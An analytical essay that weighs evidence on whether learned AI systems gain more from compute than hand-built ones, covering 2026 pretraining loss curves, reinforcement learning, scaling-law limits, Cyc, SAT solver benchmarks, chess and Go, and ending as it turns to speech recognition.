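The leading laboratories kept their losses secret for years, until OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in November 2026 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic followed in December. OpenAI measured 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric mean probability that the models gave to the correct next token thus rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's, which are higher because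 ordinary text is less predictable than code.

The loss curve was nearly flat for a long stretch, then fell more steeply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports results from two straight lines that researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

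The curve may have looked flat in late 2025 because OpenAI was not giving pretraining much more compute, rather than because pretraining had stopped responding to it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the sudden drop came when it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and put its unused compute to work. Gw does not claim to know that this is right, but it fits the dates. If it is right, the flat stretch is no evidence against premise 3, which is about what happens when a learning method does get more compute.

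The same caution applies to the steep part. Raschka takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not reached a plateau, and they do rule out a plateau at the losses OpenAI had reached by 2025. But he would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates, and OpenAI has not published that plot. Without it, nobody can say how much of the drop came from compute and how much from better methods. At Anthropic, compute apparently did not account for all of the improvement. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That limit is about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

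There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's test sample is small, that the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Newer models also train on more code, so a test made of code could overstate how much they have improved overall. Data from other models make this last concern less serious. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with public parameters on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, and found that the three sets of losses correlated strongly.

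### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

During the flat stretch, OpenAI's models still became much more capable. The gains came mostly from two other uses of compute.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or coding tasks. It writes many attempts, the program scores them, and the training procedure changes the parameters to make steps like those in the successful attempts more likely. Most of the compute goes into producing the attempts. With more compute, the model can try more problems, make more attempts at each, or write longer attempts.

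The other method is to let the trained model reason for longer before it answers. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that answers in 100. The longer reasoning lets the model try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, which loosely resembles the search in a chess program. The developer pays for training once but pays for this reasoning with every question.

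When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published curves for both methods. Accuracy on a mathematics competition exam rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, both for the compute used in reinforcement learning and for the compute used on each answer. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore again required multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor. OpenAI's charts omitted the amounts of compute, so these returns cannot be compared with those from pretraining. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, such a line must eventually flatten on any fixed exam, and the flattening shows only that the exam has become too easy.

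Reinforcement learning gets less information out of each token than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model learns from every token in the text, whereas a right-or-wrong verdict on an attempt carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from AIGI at the University of Oxford, estimates that training on very long chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. The problem gets worse as developers move on to longer tasks, and also when tasks are too hard. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a verdict carries 0.08 bits on average. This is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to need more compute. It may still be a good use of compute, because a bit about whether a program works may well be worth more than a bit about which word comes next.

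Scores on broad tests of ability kept rising during this period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The speedup began around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

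The speed-up may have been a one-time change for each company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, separates the index by laboratory and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with roughly constant growth before and after. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, it made each laboratory's progress faster but did not make it keep accelerating. Compute is also a limit, because a laboratory can raise its spending on reinforcement learning a hundredfold while it is a tiny part of the total, but once it takes up half the compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

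### Better prediction and useful ability

Scaling laws like Chinchilla's predict loss, which is related only loosely to the capabilities people buy a model for. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replying to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so it leaves out much of what makes models capable.

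oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists some of Kaplan's examples. The ability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet are also nearly equal at predicting text, but score 130, 133 and 140 respectively.

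Ivanov's 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, give a rough estimate of how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among models with equal loss, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best scores among such models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) did not show up in the loss. This half includes better training methods as well as more compute, and the data cannot separate their effects. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

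Part of the gap arises because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%. So ability at a task can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly while the loss falls smoothly. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

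The mismatch reversed in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall seven times faster but the broad capability indexes showed no comparable change in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so the gap between two models can depend on how long they reason.

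Pachocki would probably reply to examples like o3 that reinforcement learning needs something to work on. In his view, most other methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge. This is plausible and fits the table, since o1 and o3 did not need to predict text better than GPT-4o to make better use of what they had learned. Kaplan considers loss a far better guide than total training compute to what a model can do. For premise 3, this means that a forecast of loss from compute is better supported than a forecast of ability from compute.

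### Why the laws hold, and how far

There is no generally accepted explanation of why the loss follows a power law or why the exponents have the values they do. Hoffmann and colleagues had some theory to guide them: for simple two-layer networks, mathematicians expect the error from limited size to shrink as 1/N^0.5, and standard results on this kind of training suggest that the error from limited data shrinks at best as 1/D^0.5. The measured exponents are well below 0.5. If both were 0.5, ten times the compute would remove 44% of the reducible loss instead of 34%. The theory gives a reason to expect a formula of this general shape, but researchers still have to measure the exponents.

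The same form fits quite different data. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) applies it to a model that learns from measurements of individual biological cells, and the errors of the fit are mostly within 2% across 22 combinations of model size and data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds similar growth rates for the best model size and data in diffusion language models, which work on a different principle. But each fit holds only for a particular kind of network, mix of data and training recipe, as Bryant and Liu (2026) stress in *Practical Scaling Laws*.

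They also identify places where the Chinchilla formula must be wrong. As the amount of data approaches zero, the predicted loss goes to infinity, but a real model does no worse than one that gives every token equal probability. The formula also implies that a larger model is always better, though a model too large for its data can memorise them and predict new examples worse. Finally, the formula does not distinguish new text from repeated text, which matters once data run short.

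Even where it should work, its predictions are less exact than they look. Bryant and Liu fitted it to published sets of language-model runs, holding back the tenth of runs that used the most compute, then predicted the losses of those runs. The typical error was about 2% on Hoffmann's data and almost 10% on two of the other sets. Even a 2% error is large compared with the gain from more compute, because most of a good model's loss is irreducible. For a model like Chinchilla, ten times the compute would lower the total loss by only about 2.7%.

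*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the formula on runs with up to 50 times the compute of any it was fitted to, and finds that its predictions get worse as the gap widens. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that their curve of lowest loss against compute bends slightly on a logarithmic plot, so that small and large models lead to different projections, but they left this for later work. The largest budget in their fixed-compute experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 300,000 times higher.

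## What hand-built systems gain from faster machines

Scaling laws describe only learned systems. A learned system can overtake a hand-built one only if the hand-built one also gains less from the same machines, which is premise 4. How much a hand-built system gains depends on what causes its errors.

### Why a rule base stops improving

A medical expert system makes mistakes when a patient has an illness that no rule covers, or when a rule lacks an exception. A faster computer reaches the same wrong conclusion sooner. Cheaper chips do not lower the cost of the human work involved in correcting the error, because somebody still has to notice it, ask a doctor what the rule should have been, write the rule, and check that it does not upset conclusions that used to be right.

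Even rules that sound universal have exceptions. A footnote in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example that every person has a biological mother who is a different, older person. If that were true without exception, there would already have been infinitely many people. Rules can also conflict, and the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. A thousand rules form about 500,000 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. A program can find two rules that contradict each other outright, but it cannot determine by logic alone which is false.

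The best-known attempt to write down enough rules is Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984. Its subject was common sense, the knowledge that people take for granted and so rarely put in books. For example, *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) notes that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. By then the project had taken about a hundred person-years, and its staff had written about a million such statements by hand. Cyc had stored millions more, all inferred from what people had entered.

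In *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is about $7 a rule and 15,000 rules per person-year, compared with 10,000 in the first decade. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of statement, so the speed-up is uncertain. Even if it is real, rule-writing became only 50% faster over a period in which computing price-performance, growing at 37% a year, would have improved several thousandfold.

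Lenat did not expect people to write rules forever. According to Liu's account, quoted by Tsai (2025) in *Obituary for Cyc*, the plan was for Cyc to eventually know enough to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. Liu judged that Cyc never reached that point.

Cyc found some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that its developers considered it ready after 31 years. According to WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), Goldman Sachs had used it to monitor the bank's computer systems, and the Cleveland Clinic had tried it in medical research. Liu sees no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence, and adds that the secrecy of Lenat's company made matters worse. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls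 it "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, thinks that somebody still has to achieve Lenat's goal, probably by other means. Cyc's history is good evidence that rules are slow and expensive to write, but because so little was published, it is weaker evidence about how the system's error rate changed as the rules accumulated.

Faster machines helped Cyc in one way, because drawing conclusions from rules takes computation. Lenat and Marcus explain that reasoning becomes far too slow in a logical language that can express anything people say in English. Such a language has to distinguish "Every Swede has a king", where the king is the same for everybody, from "Every Swede has a mother". Most symbolic systems use something simpler, such as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between pairs of things. Lenat and Marcus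 write that the Cyc project found ways to reason in the richer language in real time.

Speed alone would not have been enough, because the number of possible arguments multiplies with each step. If ten rules could apply at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step arguments and a million possible six-step ones. Searching one step further therefore takes a machine ten times faster, which requires about seven years of growth at 37% a year. Adding knowledge makes the search harder because more rules can apply at each step. With a hundred applicable rules, searching one step further takes a machine a hundred times faster.

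The philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) wrote in *Could a Machine Think?* that classical AI, which manipulates symbols according to rules, at first kept improving as machines got faster and memories larger, but that the returns began to fall in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They gave two examples. Finding the relevant facts in a growing knowledge base became difficult because exhaustive search took too long and rules of thumb for relevance worked badly. Vision programs also took far longer than a real visual system to recognise objects, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. In *Evaluating Our Self Conception* (1993, reprinted in *Contemporary Materialism*, 1995), Paul Churchland treated the field's history as an experiment that AI researchers had been repeating for almost 25 years. He described the results as persistently negative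 but admitted that they were not decisive.

The 1990 article contains no measurements. Of its two examples, the knowledge base is better evidence for premise 4, because adding the facts it lacks also makes it slower. If a vision program gives the right answer too slowly, a faster machine would solve the problem. Unlike Sutton, the Churchlands blamed the architecture of symbol-manipulating machines, and they hoped for more from networks that work in parallel, as the brain does.

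### Models that experts specify and flexible models

Some systems that learn from data plateau in the same way. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a program that looks for cancer in X-rays. Suppose 100 details of the image are enough to give the right answer, but nobody knows in advance which of a very large number of candidates those 100 are.

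In the expert approach, specialists in radiology and oncology choose which details the program considers, and the program learns only how much weight to give each one. It can do this quickly, with little data and computation. But if 100 details matter and the specialists have chosen only 80, the error stops falling once the program has found the best weights for those 80. A flexible model, such as a deep neural network, takes in as many details as possible and works out from the data which ones matter. It needs vastly more computation to match the expert model, but with enough computation and data it can do better.

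The X-ray program is hypothetical, but Thompson and colleagues also give a real case, machine translation. Programs with hand-written grammar rules at first beat statistical ones for Urdu, Arabic and Malay, and deep learning later overtook both. The X-ray example is still useful because both of its models are statistical. The expert model stalls because people fixed its list of inputs, and it would stall even if it contained no symbols or written rules. If the experts had found all 100 details, the flexible model would have had no such advantage and would have needed much more computing power.

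Thompson and colleagues collected data from more than 1,000 research papers to find out how much more computation it takes to improve a flexible model. In theory, they write, making such a model *k* times better takes at least *k*⁴ times the computation. In image classification, the computation required had actually grown with at least the ninth power of *k*, so halving the error took about 500 times the computation instead of 16.

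### When the two curves cross

A small model with invented numbers shows how long overtaking might take. Suppose a hand-built system gets 20% of cases wrong on any machine. A learned system gets 60% wrong when its developers train it with an amount of compute C₀, and its error then falls as a power law:

learned error = 60% × (C/C₀)^(−0.1)

The two errors are equal when (C/C₀)^0.1 = 60/20 = 3, so the crossover point is at

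C/C₀ = 3^10 = 59,049

The time to get there is the logarithm of this number divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 1.37-fold growth a year, the rate for a constant budget, that is 10.99/0.315, or about 35 years. At 4.3-fold growth a year, the rate for training compute since 2010, it is 10.99/1.459, or about 7.5 years.

The compute required depends heavily on the exponent. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the learned system needs only 3^5, or 243, times the compute. Exponents of this size are realistic for image classification. The ninth power that Thompson and colleagues measured corresponds to an exponent of 0.11, and their theoretical limit corresponds to 0.25.

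The table shows what happens under other assumptions, with c standing for C/C₀:

| Hand-built error | Learned error | Compute needed | Years at 1.37× | Years at 4.3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% × c^(−0.1) | 59,000 × C₀ | 35 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 60% × c^(−0.2) | 243 × C₀ | 17 | 3.8 |
| 15% | 60% × c^(−0.1) | 1.05 million × C₀ | 44 | 9.5 |
| 20% × c^(−0.05) | 60% × c^(−0.1) | 3.5 billion × C₀ | 70 | 15 |
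| 20% × c^(−0.1) | 60% × c^(−0.1) | No crossover | – | – |
| 20% | 25% + 35% × c^(−0.1) | No crossover | – | – |

While the learned system is behind, people can keep improving the hand-built one. If they reduce its error from 20% to 15%, the learned system needs almost 18 times more compute to catch up. With a constant budget, this delays the crossover by nine years, which might well justify another round of rule-writing. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year, the delay is only two years.

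If the hand-built system also improves with compute, but more slowly, the learned system still overtakes it, though much later. If both improve at the same rate, the curves never cross, and the learned system still makes three times as many errors however powerful the machines become. The curves also never cross if the learned system's error cannot fall below 25%, for example because its data lack information it needs.

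Companies don't always choose the more accurate system either. Thompson and colleagues mention a large European supermarket chain with a deep-learning system that predicted which products customers would buy markedly better than before. The executives abandoned it because they thought it cost too much to train and run.

### Symbolic search on old and new machines

Faster machines improve hand-built programs that search, contrary to the assumption in the model's first three cases that hand-built systems gain nothing from them. Chess programs are the most famous example, but programs for the satisfiability problem (SAT) allow a cleaner test, because old and new versions still run and accept the same input format.

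A SAT problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. For example, the clauses "A or B", "not A, or C" and "not B, or not C" are all satisfied when A and C are true and B is false. A solver has to find values that satisfy every clause or show that there are none. Three variables have only eight combinations of values, but 100 variables have about 10^30, so trying them all is impractical.

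Until the late 1990s, most solvers that searched systematically used a method called DPLL, after its four inventors. A DPLL solver sets one variable, works out what follows, sets another, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Later solvers add conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). When a CDCL solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which of its choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination, so it can avoid the same dead end elsewhere in the search. Every new clause follows logically from the original ones, so this is not statistical learning, despite the name.

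Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, asked whether two decades of better hardware or two decades of better algorithms had done more for SAT. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on two computers, one with a Pentium III processor from 1999 and the other a server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. It solved this many:

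| Solver | Year | On the 1999 machine | On the 2019 machine | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 | 118 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. The two groups tied on the number of problems solved by at least one solver, with 124 each. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

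The last column is more important for premise 4. The new machine let the old solvers solve 27 more problems on average, and the new solvers 97 more. The old solvers averaged 53 problems on the old machine. Replacing only the solvers added 41, and replacing both the solvers and the machine added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains of 27 and 41. Much of the progress came from algorithms that could make use of a faster machine.

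Solvers by different people differ in more than their basic method, so Fichte and colleagues also ran a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote several generations of the technique in a uniform style, without special programming tricks. Knuth's plain DPLL solver solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while his CDCL solver solved 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. When a separate program simplified each problem first, the DPLL solver solved 4 problems on the old machine and 45 on the new one.

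The likely explanation is again that the possibilities multiply with each extra variable. If each one doubles the work, a machine 100 times faster can handle only about seven more. A method that rules out large parts of the search slows this growth, so the same increase in speed lets it solve many more problems.

The test problems probably favoured the newer solvers. They came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used this set to tune their programs. Fichte and colleagues also suspect that tuning for modern hardware is one reason MapleSat19 did so badly on the old machine. However, the new solvers already solved about 95% of the problems, which left little room for improvement on the new machine, so the experiment may understate what they gain from hardware.

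The experiment also tested only solvers that do one thing at a time, because the old machine could not run many calculations in parallel. The results do not show how much SAT solvers would gain from parallel chips. The experiment shows that symbolic programs can gain a great deal from faster machines, which refutes the version of premise 4 on which they gain nothing. But it did not include a learned system, so it cannot show whether symbolic programs gain less than learned systems do.

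SAT solvers avoid Cyc's difficulty because their clauses define the problem completely. People still have to write the clauses, or a program that generates them, but after that no further fact about the world can change the answer. A solver fails when it runs out of time or memory, and better hardware can ease both limits. In the blog post *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI*, the applied mathematician John D. Cook draws a similar boundary. He recommends tools such as SAT solvers when people understand what is going on and can write down the logical requirements, even a very large set of them, and statistics for a program meant to do everything.

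### Learned models with symbolic checkers

Some systems combine hand-built programs with statistical learning, and they have gone furthest in formal mathematics. Every step in a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by a small set of fixed rules. A proof checker such as Lean is a hand-built program that applies those rules. A language model writes a proof in the checker's language, and the checker either accepts it or reports where it fails. If it fails, the model tries again.

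The checker makes it worthwhile to spend more compute on attempts. Suppose a model's attempt at a step is right only 1% of the time, and the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is

1 − 0.99^n

which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. Without a checker, someone would have to find the few correct attempts among hundreds of wrong ones. With one, the system can discard the wrong attempts automatically. The checker's own rules never need to improve. Its weak point is the statement of the theorem, because it cannot tell whether the formal version means what the mathematicians intended.

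In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. A month earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

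Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had human arguments to follow. Even so, these projects weaken the usual explanation of why hand-built systems plateau. Writing formal proofs used to be slow human work, much like writing rules for Cyc, and here machine time replaced most of it. A model could in principle write the rules for a rule base in the same way. But while a proof checker can verify each step of a proof, logic alone can't establish whether a statement about tables or peanut butter is true. A model that wrote millions of common-sense rules would make mistakes, and finding them would again take people or data.

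Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine language models with formal reasoning. They complained that ChatGPT told them Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then claimed there was no way to know whether he dies. The proofs of 2026 support their claim that explicit reasoning lets a program check every step of a long argument. But a proof checker contains no large store of curated facts and rules of thumb, so the proofs do not support their claim that AI needs one.

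### Symbolic or scalable

Whether a system is symbolic does not reliably predict how much it gains from faster machines. Cyc and the CDCL solvers are both symbolic, but a faster machine roughly doubled the number of problems the newest solvers could handle and could not supply Cyc's missing rules. Graham's spam filter is statistical, yet once it has counted the words in his mail, a faster computer will not make it more accurate. The X-ray model with 80 chosen details, which is also statistical, stops improving too.

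A better guide to whether a program will gain from faster machines is whether more computation can remove its remaining errors. It can if the program ran out of time, or if its model is too small or was not trained for long enough on the available data, but not if the program lacks a fact that only a person or new data can supply. Premise 4 is therefore true of rule bases such as Cyc but false as a general claim about symbolic AI. This fits with Sutton naming search alongside learning.

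People could call a method "scalable" only after it has won, which would make the claim circular. Researchers can avoid this by running an unchanged program on a faster machine and counting its errors, as Fichte and colleagues did. The result is not always obvious beforehand. On the 1999 machine, Grasp was easily the best of the three old solvers, with 73 problems solved, and siege was the worst, with 37. On the 2019 machine, siege solved 93 and Grasp 76.

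## The record in chess, Go, speech, vision and language

Sutton's examples are contests in which a general method beat one built on human knowledge. The winner usually had a faster computer than earlier entrants, but it also had a new algorithm or more data, and hardly anyone reran the losing program on the winner's machine. Determining whether cheaper computation caused the result requires a closer look at each case.

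### Chess

Elo ratings measure playing strength in chess and Go. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 242 points gives 0.80.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Among the 31 programs in their main comparison, a tenfold increase in speed was associated with a gain of 242 Elo, and differences in speed accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. Programs became 38% faster each year on average. At 242 Elo per tenfold increase, that would add 34 Elo a year, nearly all of the 37.6 they gained.

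These correlations cannot separate the effects of hardware and software. Both improved over the same sixty years, so a regression on speed alone includes the effect of better software in its estimate for speed. Even if extra speed were useless and programmers had one good idea a year, ratings would still rise in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of each year's speed. The measure of speed is also ambiguous. For chess, it is the number of positions a program examines per second, which rises when programmers write tighter code, even on the same machine, and falls when they add detail to the scoring formula.

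Thompson and colleagues base their claim about causes on how engineers and owners make spending decisions, not on the regressions. They point out that engineers in these fields test whether more computing power improves results before paying for it, and that owners have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster machines. They concede that this argument may be weaker for chess after 1997, when the machines became cheaper.

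Chess also provides evidence that better software can make up for much slower hardware. One experiment found that a modern program would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion of the time, on a 100-megahertz PC from 1994. The experimenter took Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 with a hand-written scoring formula, and limited the number of positions it could examine. A PC of the mid-1990s would have managed about 6,000 a second, while Deep Blue averaged 126 million, roughly 20,000 times as many, in its 1997 match against Kasparov.

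The same experiment gives better evidence that speed matters than the historical data does, because the program stayed the same. A tenfold speed-up added about 310 Elo at the speed of the 1994 PC, but only about 100 at the speed of a fast PC from around 2020. The historical line probably stayed straight because programmers kept finding better uses for extra speed, as they did with SAT solvers. Computing power also helped them improve the software. Stockfish's developers test changes over tens of thousands of games, which nobody had the computing power to do in 1994.

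### Deep Blue and the arrival of learning

Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory to massive, deep search. This fits an early aim of the machine's designers. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls wanting to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, which had reached master level in 1983, ran a thousand times faster.

The final year of the project fits Sutton's account less well. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 by 4–2. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the team then more than doubled the number of chess chips, from 216 to 480. But they judged the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the scoring formula, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Some new features corrected weaknesses that had shown up against Kasparov or in practice games with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.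 One feature, which recognised that a rook can be useful behind a pawn that is about to capture, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. The team set most of the weights by hand and used automatic tools in only two places.

Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½–2½. Its typical speed had roughly doubled since the first match, from 50–100 million positions a second to 100–200 million. The team had estimated for planning purposes that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo, so the doubling should have added about 60. The score in the first match corresponds to a rating 120 points below Kasparov's, and the score in the rematch to one 58 points above it, a gain of nearly 180. Six games are too few for a reliable rating, but the estimate does not support the idea that speed alone turned the defeat into a victory. Speed counted for more over a longer period. Deep Blue's predecessor Deep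 Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second in 1988, and by the same rule the 180-fold increase since then should have added about 450 Elo. Campbell and colleagues decline to name a single cause of Deep Blue's success.

Learning became important in top-level chess only twenty years later, with AlphaZero. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 against the 2016 version of Stockfish. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because its neural network did far more calculation on each one. DeepMind had used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games. The two programs differed in their search, their scoring and their hardware, so the match does not show how much each difference contributed to the result.

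Stockfish's developers made a much cleaner comparison in August 2020, when they added a small neural network that could replace the hand-written scoring formula. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because each move changes only a few of its inputs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two tests, in which both versions had the same time and the same number of threads (calculations running side by side):

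| Time and threads for each side | Network won | Hand-written formula won | Draws | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, 1 thread | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 93 Elo |
| 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move, 8 threads | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89 Elo |

This is close to the fair test of premise 4, since the two versions differ only in how they score positions. The second test allowed up to 16 times as much compute, and the network's lead stayed at about 90 Elo. Its ratio of wins to losses rose from 2.8 to 4.8, but draws also rose, from 45% to 61% of games. So the learned formula was clearly better, but on the Elo scale the hand-written one gained about as much from the extra compute.

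Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the version with the network examined positions at half the previous speed, so its advantage did not come from deeper search either. The network was trained on millions of positions that a chess program had already scored by searching ahead, at first with a hand-written formula. By 2021, Stockfish was at least 400 Elo stronger than its version of early 2016. The developers removed the hand-written formula in Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, but people still design the search around the network.

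### Go

Go fits Sutton's account better. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, so looking far ahead is much harder. Hand-written rules for scoring positions also worked badly, because the value of a stone depends on distant parts of the board. Programs such as The Many Faces of Go relied on patterns and rules their programmers had entered, and stayed far below professional level.

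The first breakthrough in Go came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays out many games from the current position, largely at random, and records how often each move leads to a win. It then spends more time on the moves that are doing well. The method needs no formula for judging a position, and its averages become more accurate with more simulated games, so extra computing power helps directly. One such program, MoGo, ran on a supercomputer in 2008.

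Go programs could not match professionals until DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues' rough estimate is that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

Across 104 data points from Go, they found a gain of 246 Elo per tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as in chess. But computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation, and the typical error of the fit was about 400 Elo, compared with 180 in chess. Some of the scatter is noise, since the ratings were inferred from the strength of human opponents and the number of handicap stones. Some probably also comes from the introduction of tree search and later neural networks, which each let programs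 play much better on similar hardware.

The Go data also measure the speed of the machine that plays the game, not the compute used in training. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned only by playing against itself, ran on a single machine with four TPUs. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol using 48 TPUs. Comparing playing speed alone overstates how much of this improvement came from software, because AlphaGo Zero had first played millions of training games. Go still strongly supports the claim that search and learning beat hand-written knowledge, but it gives weaker support to any particular number of Elo points per FLOP.

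### Speech recognition

In Sutton's simplified account of the history of speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods based on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract in a 1970s competition. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored the competition.

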